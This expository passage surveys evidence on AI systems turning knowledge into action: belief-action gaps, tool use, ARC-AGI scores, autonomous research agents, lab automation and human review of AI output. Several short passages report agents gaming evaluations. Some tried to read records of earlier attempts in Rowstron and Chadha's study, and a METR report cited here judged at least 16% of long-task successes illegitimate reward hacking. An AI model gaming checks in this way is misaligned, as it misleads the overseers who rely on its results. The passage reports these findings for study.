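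The researchers calculated a *belief-action gap*, which is the expected value of the best move given the model's estimated beliefs, minus the expected value of the move it made. If moving right is worth 2.0 given those beliefs and the model moves up, which is worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its estimated beliefs were less precise after reasoning, so the improvement in its moves did not come from knowing its location more precisely.

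These averages are rough. In new cases, the estimated values predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning and 29% before it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

Okcu and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by asking the model about its surroundings. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. They also tracked which move the model favoured at different points in its reasoning. In a sample of 682 changes in the favoured move, only 14 came with a change in the correctness of any of its six reports about the maze. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six reports were correct throughout.

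The text the model had just written influenced its moves much more. When the researchers added a sentence saying that its second choice was the correct move, the model always switched to that move if it had been less than 70% sure of its first choice, and switched 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed its choice about one time in ten. So this model's moves depend heavily on the last thing in its reasoning, and a true belief that doesn't come up there may have little effect.

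### Asking the right question at the right time

A similar gap can appear even when no action is needed. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected science questions that have no valid answer. In one, a collection of card decks contains 543 club cards, Jake takes 561 of them and then returns 111, and the question is how many are left. Jake can't take more cards than there are, but a model may simply calculate 543 − 561 + 111 = 93. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, said that 95.0% of the test questions were flawed when asked whether they were, but pointed out the flaw in only 10.8% when just asked to answer them. For GPT-4, the figures were 88.1% and 34.9%.

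Every question in the test was flawed, so a model that called all questions flawed would have scored 100%, and the 95.0% may overstate how well Qwen could recognise flaws. Still, it evidently had a good deal of knowledge that it didn't use. Ahn and colleagues then trained Qwen on its own outputs, both its straightforward answers and its judgements about flaws. The trained model begins each response by choosing whether to diagnose the question or answer it. It pointed out flaws in 67.8% of the test questions unprompted. Its score on GPQA, a set of hard but valid science questions, hardly changed, so it had not simply learned to object to everything. Because the judgements used in training were Qwen's own, its knowledge of what was wrong with the questions did not come from a better model, and the training taught it when to use that knowledge.

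Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, come closer to action. They tested 18 models on whether to use software tools. Asked for the capital of France and today's weather there, a model should answer the first part from memory and look up the second. For each task, the researchers asked the model which tools it would need without letting it use them. They also gave it the task with the tools available and recorded which ones it used. On tasks that required tools, four of the models compare as follows:

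| Model | Right in both | Named the right tools but used them wrongly | Named the wrong tools but used the right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 53% | 44% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 92% | 4% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 51% | 45% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 86% | 9% | 3% |

A version of Qwen3 trained to reason before it replies almost closed the gap. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons, but its gap was as wide as that of Qwen3 without reasoning. Writing out reasoning is therefore not enough to close the gap, though DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025 and its result may not apply to later models.

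In 45% of the tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5.5, one of the newest models in the test, correctly said that no tool was necessary and then used one anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did so in 42%. This may be sensible, just as a person who can do a sum in her head may still check it on a calculator, and Claude completed 96% of these tasks successfully. It is also uncertain whether all these tasks could be done without tools, because a language model decided which tools a model should be able to do without. Human annotators agreed with about 90% of its labels in a sample of 400 tools. These results are therefore better evidence of wasted effort than of an inability to act on a correct judgment.

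### Static and interactive puzzles

We can also look for a difference by comparing puzzles a system can solve on paper with puzzles it has to play. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, publishes both kinds. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what counts as winning, and how to win.

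By February 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 had reached 84.6%. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 the next month, it reported that people could solve all of the games, while the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. The difference between answering and acting may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests differ in other ways as well. ARC-AGI-2 had been public for about a year, so developers had time to train models on similar puzzles. When it was new, leading models scored only a few per cent on it, although it involved no interaction. ARC-AGI-3 also requires the player to discover the goal, which ARC-AGI-2 in effect provides. Its score depends on how many actions a player uses compared with people, so a model that eventually wins after many unnecessary actions still scores badly. A fair comparison would need the same puzzles in both forms, with the rules written out in one and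 left for the player to discover in the other.

The low scores didn't last. In September 2026, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. The foundation and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) call these scaffolds *harnesses*. The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which works the same way for models from every company, so the foundation uses that score to compare Astra with other models. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's *context*, the text a model receives at each call.

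The same model scored 37 points higher on the same games when a different program, or harness, managed its context. A player that loses track of what it has tried can't make good use of what it knows about the game. Whether to credit the model with the extra points depends on what one counts as part of the system. Someone who wants to win the games will count the model and harness together, but a comparison between models should use the same harness for all of them.

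### A difference in kind or a matter of training?

It looks like developers can train away much of the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. Qwen learned to use its own judgements about flawed questions, a small Gemma model learned to explore, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to more than 60% in half a year. Sometimes training isn't even necessary. Gemma often scored the right button highest in its reasoning but didn't press it. A short program that read those scores and pressed the button with the highest one would have been right in about 87% of cases, far more often than Gemma was.

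But that program also shows that Ryle's regress argument is partly right. Suppose the developer had instead added a line to Gemma's instructions telling it to press the button it had chosen. The model might not follow that instruction, and a further instruction to follow it would have the same problem. At some point, something has to turn instructions into action without needing further instructions. The processor does this in an ordinary program, and the network itself does it in a trained model. Training can improve this part of a system, but can't replace it with a longer list of truths. In this sense, knowing and doing differ in kind, and they would still differ in a machine that always did what it had worked out to be best.

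The short program works because there are few buttons and the rule for choosing between them is explicit. Nobody can use a book about cycling to write such a program for riding a bicycle. A robot that has read the book still has to learn how far its own wheel turns when it pushes the handlebar, and how quickly it must respond when it begins to fall. Practice in a simulator helps only as far as the simulated bicycle behaves like the real one. Practice is hardest to get for rare emergencies and for moves that can't be undone, where mistakes also do the most harm.

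Longer tasks also reopen the gap between knowing and doing that training had closed on shorter ones. To keep the same success rate on a task ten times as long, an agent needs to make about a tenth as many unrepaired errors per step, and real projects, including scientific ones, can run to thousands of steps. The same arithmetic applies to a person carrying out a model's advice. A written exam doesn't measure how many of those errors remain. On the button problem, for example, an examiner who marked only Gemma's working would have given it 87%.

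## How does an agent run a research loop?

Many steps in a scientific project repeat one short cycle. The researcher thinks of several hypotheses that would explain what she has seen and chooses an experiment whose result depends on which of them is true. She runs it, revises her confidence in each hypothesis, and either stops or repeats the cycle. An answering system can help with every step except running the experiment. An agent with the right effectors can do that too, so it can run the whole loop by itself.

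### Choosing an experiment

Suppose a biologist knows that yeast needs a certain enzyme to make a nutrient, and that exactly one of four genes, A to D, codes for the enzyme. She thinks all four are equally likely. She can delete genes from a strain of yeast and see whether it still grows when its food lacks the nutrient. (She deletes them herself, instead of looking for wild yeast without them, for the same reason the hospital needed a trial.) If she deletes only A and the yeast stops growing, she knows A is the gene, but if it grows, three genes remain. If she deletes A and B together, two genes remain whether or not the yeast grows.

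Her uncertainty can be measured in bits, using the formula H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each hypothesis. Four equally likely hypotheses give 2 bits. The *expected information gain* of an experiment e is the amount by which she can expect it to reduce her uncertainty:

EIG(e) = H − Σᵣ P(r | e) · Hᵣ

Here r is a possible result and Hᵣ is the uncertainty remaining after it. Deleting A and B always narrows the candidates to two equally likely genes, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Deleting only A identifies the gene a quarter of the time and leaves three equally likely candidates (log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits) the rest of the time. On average 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits remain, so the gain is 0.81 bits. Deleting all four genes gains nothing, because the yeast will stop growing whichever hypothesis is true.

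An experiment with a lower gain can be the better choice if it takes less time. If deleting one gene takes a week and deleting two takes a fortnight, the single deletion yields 0.81 bits a week and the double deletion only 0.5. Errors also matter, because if the growth test is wrong 10% of the time, the gain from deleting A and B falls from 1 bit to 0.53. If that strain then fails to grow, she should put A and B at 45% each and C and D at 5% each, rather than ruling out C and D.

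She also has to decide when to stop, because experiments take time and money. Suppose she is 95% sure of her answer and a mistake would cost £1,000. Even a perfect test would save her only £50 on average, so she shouldn't pay £200 for one.

The formula can only rank experiments relative to the hypotheses she has already thought of. If the enzyme comes from a fifth gene, the yeast will keep growing when she deletes A and B, and when she deletes C and D. She can infer from these results that something is wrong with her list, but she has to come up with the fifth gene in some other way.

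### Albert and its invented worlds

Sceptics argue that a language model can discover only simple variations on laws it has met in its training data, however many instruments it controls. To test this, Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, built a system called Albert for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Albert is a scaffold that calls the same language model in five roles:

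1. The *Explorer* makes some first observations with the instruments. It runs only once.
2. The *Theorist* reads the results so far and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment to test each.
3. The *Director* chooses which hypothesis to test next, or decides that the theory is complete and submits it.
4. The *Technician* carries out the chosen experiment without changing the plan.
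5. The *Chronicler* condenses old records when they become too long for the model to read at once.

The Theorist, Director and Technician repeat their steps for up to 24 hours. Because the roles are separate, the researchers could often tell whether a failure came from poor hypotheses, a bad choice of experiment, clumsy execution or a detail lost in a summary.

Albert worked in five simulated worlds, based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a network of causes. Each had three to six instruments and about five hidden laws. These laws made experiments turn out quite differently than they would on Earth, so a model couldn't find them by remembering a textbook. Each model had three attempts at each world, and Rowstron and Chadha counted the laws it found in its best attempt.

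The results varied a lot between worlds. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship in the causal world, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all but one. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five laws and Gemini only two. Neither found more than three of the five laws in ecology, physics or genetics, and those worlds had some laws that no tested model found. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones.

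So the sceptics' claim looks too strong, at least for small worlds. But the scoring was generous. It used the best of three attempts, so a model that finds all of a world's laws in 30% of its attempts would be credited with finding them all about 66% of the time. It also didn't penalise false laws, so a theory with three true laws and two invented ones scored as well as one with only the three true laws, whereas a real scientist would have to find out which two to discard. Rowstron and Chadha also wonder whether models that help to write such worlds make them too easy for other models. They keep the laws secret so that they don't enter training data, but this prevents outsiders from judging how strange the laws are. The instruments were also simulated, so the models didn't have to deal with leaks, jams or cleaning.

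In early runs, some agents found the records of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing experiments. Outside a test, reading past records would be good practice, since a scientist who ignores earlier work wastes time. Rowstron and Chadha had to cut off access to the records because they wanted to measure discovery.

In a second task, Albert had to design an alloy by choosing the amounts of 40 ingredients, each between 0 and 1. Every experiment returned noisy measurements of four properties, such as hardness, and each experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. The researchers compared four set-ups. In the simplest, the model used the instruments directly. In the others, it could also write its own programs, keep notes on strategy from one attempt to the next, or do both. They ran 50 attempts with each of four models in each set-up, and found "surprisingly little automatic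 benefit" from these added abilities.

The records of the attempts show why. With programming allowed, GPT-5.4 averaged about 35 experiments and mostly wrote short scripts that varied its best alloy so far. Gemini 3.1 found better alloys on average but ran about 159 experiments. It often wrote large optimisation programs, some of which ran out of time or memory. A model that can write an optimiser also needs to judge which one it has the resources to run.

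Measurement noise could also mislead Albert, because the final score depended on the alloy's true quality. Suppose 20 alloys all have a true hardness of 50, and the measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the highest of the 20 readings will be about 59. If an agent picks the alloy with that reading and stops, it won't learn that the reading was high by luck, which it would discover by measuring the alloy again.

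### Robots that do the experiments

The yeast example is a simplified version of work by a robot scientist called Adam, which Ross King and colleagues described in *Science* in 2009. Adam started from a model of yeast metabolism that included enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. It proposed candidate genes, took strains lacking those genes from a freezer, grew them in different mixtures of nutrients, and analysed the growth curves. Its hypotheses came from logical inference, long before large language models existed. People built the model, kept the machine supplied and removed its waste.

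In 2004, King's group had already studied how to choose experiments. A program that considered both cost and likely usefulness matched human performance. It spent about a third as much as a program that always ran the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as one that chose at random.

More recent laboratories use a wider range of methods. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026), a survey, describes a robot chemist that moves freely around a laboratory and a system called CAMEO, which uses statistical methods to decide which material to examine next. Some newer systems use a language model to make this choice. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, researchers from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory run by robots to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture that contains the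 working parts of cells but no living cells. OpenAI explains that such mixtures have many interacting ingredients, and that it isn't always obvious which way a small change will shift the result.

GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, and the robots mixed the liquids, kept them warm and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the measurements and designed the next batch. According to R&D World, the system ran 36,000 reactions in six months, or about 200 a day. The protein cost 40% less per gram than with the best earlier method, and each litre yielded 27% more protein. If both figures use the same baseline, a litre of the mixture became about 24% cheaper (0.6 × 1.27 = 0.76), and the higher yield accounts for the rest of the saving.

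People chose the problem and the measure of success, and they still oversaw the laboratory's procedures and safety checks. Both companies also have a financial interest in the result, since one sells the model and the other sells time in the laboratory.

A comparison with earlier methods can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5 and how much from running so many reactions. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review since extended to cover 2026, says the right comparison is with a strong automated laboratory that has no language model. One candidate is RoboChem-Flex, a low-cost system from 2026 that tunes chemical reactions by Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far, then tries settings that look either promising or uncertain. It needs no knowledge of chemistry beyond a list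 of the settings it may change, which a person has to write.

A language model might contribute by reading the literature, suggesting an ingredient that isn't on the list, or noticing that a result makes no chemical sense. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports a 2025 study of laboratory agents in which skill at answering questions about the field did not reliably carry over to designing, running and analysing experiments. The review concludes that language models can close parts of the loop within a limited apparatus, but that nobody has yet shown a general scientist that works unattended.

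### Research done entirely on a computer

In machine learning, the experiments are programs, so an agent needs only a command line to run them. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes one such system, The AI Scientist. It proposes ideas and drops any that are too close to published work. It then writes code for an experiment, runs several variants, and builds the next round on the best one. Finally, it writes a paper and reviews it.

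Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper averaged 6.33, above the usual threshold for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any that passed. This was a milestone because the system had written every word and line of code. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, three ordinary submissions would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, if the decisions were independent. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

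The researchers also chose the most promising outputs at each stage by hand. Deciding which line of work deserves more effort is one of the steps of the research loop, and people did part of it here. As the researchers point out, the system would have produced the same papers without this selection, along with others, but at a higher total cost.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without this kind of help. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, another leading conference, but had not yet made public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar data. They gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each paper, six days, $3,000 for calls to the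 model, and separate funds for computing. The original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote as they would any conference submission.

The agents did the engineering very well. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, although people had to fix a bug in the scaffold and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, eleven collaborators answered a question about whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and nine expected that they would. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

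The agents' first hypotheses were good and resembled the ones the human researchers had started with, but the agents ran into trouble when they tested them. The agent working on tables tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no such detector could exist, with more than 100 hours left. It had tested the ideas on small or artificial data sets and treated weak negative results as conclusive. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a small experiment would show the effect 30% of the time if it is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. The expected information gain is less than 0.1 bits, and if the experiment shows nothing, the probability that the idea is right should fall only to about 42%.

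The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents repeatedly asked an AI reviewer to assess their drafts, and it never accepted one. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

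Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, using up the $3,000 in just over two days, but its paper had many of the same faults. Two papers are still a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't just report that they had made no progress, which may have pushed them towards negative results. But reviewer bias can't explain why an agent stopped exploring after five hours.

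### What the companies report about their own research

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published self-reported figures on how far AI had taken over their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a member of its research staff. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It counts the hours agents run, including those spent on ideas that come to nothing.

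More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by stage of research and found that very little of it was high-level planning. That measure could understate the agents' role, since a decision to abandon a project takes only a sentence. But OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

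According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On the automation scale Anthropic used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI, "leads" means that the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and it did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

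Anthropic based these figures on internal messages and documents, so outsiders can't check them without access to the same records. A review of an earlier Anthropic report gives some reason for caution. That report relied partly on a staff survey, and in May METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the survey was small, had flawed questions, and gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The new index doesn't use that survey, but Anthropic still decides what counts as leading.

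These figures are consistent with Kirgis and colleagues' results. When Claude leads a task, someone has already decided that the task is worth doing and given Claude an instruction. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also did most of the work from a general instruction. The agents failed at judging whether their evidence was good enough and when to change direction, but a supervisor at Anthropic could make those judgments for them.

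### Why some loops are faster than others

In mathematics, a program can check a formal proof in seconds or minutes, and a programmer can often test a code change just as quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* contrasts this with biology, where ideas have to be tested in a laboratory and experiments take time and money. Suppose a biologist spends one day planning an experiment and analysing its result, and her cells take six days to grow. She can complete 52 cycles a year. If an agent cuts the planning and analysis to a minute, she can complete about 61. The same reduction could take a programmer who spends a day thinking about a one-minute test from about one cycle a day to 720.

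A laboratory can make up for slow experiments by running many at once, as the GPT-5 system did. But the agent then has to choose all the experiments in a batch before it sees any of their results. In the earlier example of a threshold between 0 and 1, ten tests chosen one after another narrow the threshold to a gap of 1/1024. With two batches, the agent needs 62 tests for the same precision: 31 evenly spaced points narrow the gap to 1/32, and 31 more inside that gap narrow it to 1/1024. If each test takes six days, the two batches take 12 days and the ten sequential tests take 60. Batching is attractive when robots run the tests, because they lower the cost of extra tests but can't make cells grow faster.

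Research on a computer can be slow too. One of the tests in Kirgis and colleagues' study took nine hours on three processors, and training a large model takes far longer. OpenAI expects computing power to limit research more as other obstacles disappear, and expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Suppose agents do 80% of the work on a project ten times faster, and people do the other 20% at the same speed as before. A project that took 100 days now takes 28, and people's part grows from 20% of the total time to about 70%. Even infinitely fast agents could only reduce the total to 20 days.

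### When the measure of success is wrong

A fast loop is useful only if the agent can tell good results from bad ones. In the protein experiment, the robots measured how brightly the mixture glowed, because the protein is fluorescent. Suppose some ingredient also glowed. An agent that kept whatever raised the reading would add more of it, and the reading would go up without any more protein. Repeating the measurement helps with the lucky alloy but would not help here, because the ingredient would glow every time. The more experiments the agent ran, the more likely it would be to find such an ingredient.

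Software agents sometimes pass a test in ways its designers didn't intend, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a May 2026 METR report in which reviewers re-examined successful runs on tasks that would take a person more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. If an agent is learning from its own results, it will mistake such a run for a real success and base its next attempt on it.

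Research quality is especially hard to measure. Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer that matched human reviewers on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and bad papers, but it made different mistakes. On recent papers, it accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected, whereas human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment wrongly accepted 17%. It rejected 17% of the good papers, compared with 52% for the human reviewers.

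This matters when most papers are bad. Suppose an agent writes 100 papers, of which 10 are good. With these error rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 55 of them, including 8 good ones. Human reviewers would accept about 20, including 5 good ones. An agent that relied on the automated reviewer to decide when a project was finished would usually stop with a bad paper.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their agents, which abandoned more appealing claims and reported negative results honestly. But when the most lenient of several AI reviewers recommended accepting an early draft, both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Their own reviewer was stricter, but it mostly called the drafts "weak rejects" while the human experts thought they were far worse, so the agents may have believed that a few more caveats would be enough.

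One safeguard is to check the final result with a method the agent couldn't use during its search. A chemist could weigh the purified protein instead of measuring its glow. Similarly, King's team confirmed the robot Adam's conclusions with manual experiments.

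## What changes when people carry out the answers?

After the robot Adam had acted, King's team checked its work by repeating it by hand. In the more familiar arrangement, a system gives advice, and a person decides whether to follow it and then does the work. The person may catch the system's mistakes, but also takes time and makes other mistakes.

### Waiting for people

Suppose a laboratory's research cycle takes 16 hours. A model spends 1 hour analysing the last result and choosing the next experiment. Another 7 hours pass before someone approves the proposal and loads the samples, and the instruments then run for 8 hours.

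| Change | Hours per cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1 |
| The model thinks instantly | 15 | 1.07 |
| Nobody has to wait for people | 9 | 1.78 |
| Both | 8 | 2 |

This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a step takes up a share f of the total time and someone makes it s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

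Thinking takes up only 1/16 of the cycle, so even an infinitely fast model would speed up the cycle by a factor of only 16/15. For the same reason, infinitely fast agents could cut the hundred-day project only to 20 days.

The wait matters more as the model gets better. If an older model had needed 25 hours for the thinking, the cycle would have taken 40 hours, and removing the 7-hour wait would have made it only 1.21 times faster. Gwern gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Improving the program can never make it trade more than twice as fast, and its competitors may not have an overseer.

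But the seven hours spent waiting for a person might consist of five minutes of thought and a night's sleep. If the laboratory organised a rota so that someone always responded within an hour, the cycle would take 10 hours, a speed-up of 1.6, and people would still approve every experiment.

### Good advice and poor results

People also have to be able to do what the advice says. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, one group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading language models of the time. In the group with models, 5.2% (4 of 77) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) in the group without them.

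The trial had too few successes to show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants with models tended to get further through the steps, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that they were about 1.4 times as likely as the others to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The models also date from mid-2025. But they already did very well on written tests of biological knowledge, so it was reasonable to expect a large benefit, and the trial didn't find one.

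One likely reason is that an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may not know that anything is wrong. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single model, perhaps because a video shows people what to do with their hands. Between weeks two and eight, the people with models came to see them as less helpful, while the people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

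When a person carries out a system's advice, her own errors limit how much better advice can help, just as, under Amdahl's law, the part of a program that isn't sped up limits the overall speedup. Suppose a task has ten steps, the advice is right 99% of the time at each step, and the person carries out each step correctly 90% of the time. If any mistake ruins the task, she succeeds 32% of the time. Perfect advice would raise this only to 35%, whereas halving her own error rate would raise it to 54%. A robot could make such errors too, and for many kinds of manual work it would make more than a person.

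### More code than people can review

In software, a model can often do the work itself, and people mostly check it. A programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 a plan to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

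The company reached its target in the tenth month. By the more cautious estimate, AI use increased each developer's output about 1.5 times, and the rest of the rise may have had other causes. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

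People reviewed more code than before, but they also left more unreviewed. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with a human review rose from about 89 to about 211, and the number without one rose from about 11 to about 99.

It isn't clear how much harm this did. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that works now but will be hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on AI tools.

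Public code shows a similar pattern, with some exceptions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub got no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing on the rest. When people did get involved, they were often giving an agent its next instruction instead of judging the code independently. *On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at pull requests that people and AI wrote together. Most closed without an explicit review, and 67.5% came from people who didn't own the code they were changing. Those contributors' changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than core members' changes.

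*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI code. The rate fell below 30% among a group the study calls "fleet operators", but it was already only about 50% for that group in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI can't fully explain the group's lower rate.

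### The economic case for agents

Gwern argues that agents will displace tools because people want advice only as a means to a result. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to reach her destination, preferably without driving, and someone who asks which share to buy wants to make a profit. A company that sells the result has an advantage over one that sells instructions, and a company or an army that keeps people in the loop may lose to one that doesn't. He therefore expects customers to prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse.

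He adds that people get worse at checking as they do less of the work themselves, like drivers who always follow their satnav. His example is "advanced chess", in which people and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

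A firm should stop checking an agent's actions when the checks cost more than they save. Suppose it costs £5 in wages and delay for a person to check each action. If one action in 100 is a mistake that would cost £1,000, and the person catches 80% of the mistakes, each check saves £8 on average and is worth making. The saving falls to £4, and the firm should drop the check, if either the agent improves to one mistake in 200 or the person gets bored and catches only 40% of the mistakes. But if each mistake would cost £100,000, checking the improved agent at the original 80% catch rate saves £400 per action, so the firm should keep checking.

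The economic pressure is therefore strongest where mistakes cost little, and much weaker where they are ruinous. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents. The calculation also assumes that the firm bears the cost of its own mistakes. If its customers or the public bear it instead, the firm has less reason to check than society does.

### Bounded services under human decision

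Karnofsky argued for tools because they let the user reconsider an answer before acting on it. Gwern's argument implies that this safeguard also slows the user down.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, tries to keep both the protection and the speed. He expects advanced AI to be many separate services, each performing a limited task. Some of these services may be agents, but getting the benefits doesn't require building a single agent with its own goals. He distinguishes three roles for people in research and development. *Participation* means acting inside the loop, which can delay it. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results, and *monitoring* means watching for danger so that someone can intervene. People can do both of these from outside the loop. In the laboratory example, someone who sets the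 aims once a week and can stop the instruments at any time adds no time to the 9-hour cycle.

Drexler makes this argument about research on basic AI technology, and says that applications with direct effects on the world raise different concerns. For decisions in general, he agrees with Gwern that competition will favour letting AI systems make fast "tactical" ones, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. But he thinks people will keep making "strategic" ones, where the stakes are higher and there is time to think. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from.

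He also answers the claim that people just want results by saying that they often don't know exactly which result they want until they see some options. A client who looks at three plans for a house may realise that she cares more about a big kitchen than a third bedroom. An agent that built the first plan without asking would be faster, but she might get the wrong house. The driver on her way to the airport doesn't have this problem, because she knew where she was going before she asked. Gwern's argument is therefore strongest when people already know what they want and the only question is how to get it.

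In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares his proposal to the way people already run large projects. Competing AI models draft plans and criticise each other's. People choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems, and specialised systems then carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, describes this as shifting attention from single systems to an ecology of them and the institutions that would direct it.

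The weak point is the line between tactics and strategy. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a person made the strategic decision to double output. The target was based on the number of merged pull requests, with no standard for how carefully anyone should read them. Human review then declined as the organisation tried to keep up with the volume. People can keep the right to make the big decisions and still lose track of the combined effect of the small ones. Drexler also suggests that a leader under time pressure could scan a menu of options and make a quick, intuitive choice. She would keep her authority but rely almost entirely on whoever, or whatever, wrote the menu.

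### How the forecasts turned out

A forum post, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, compares early forecasts. In 2012, Karnofsky wrote that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly the range of abilities that people have. Yudkowsky replied that such tools would be hard to build and were not obviously what developers would or should aim for. Gwern predicted that agents would be more intelligent and more profitable than tools.

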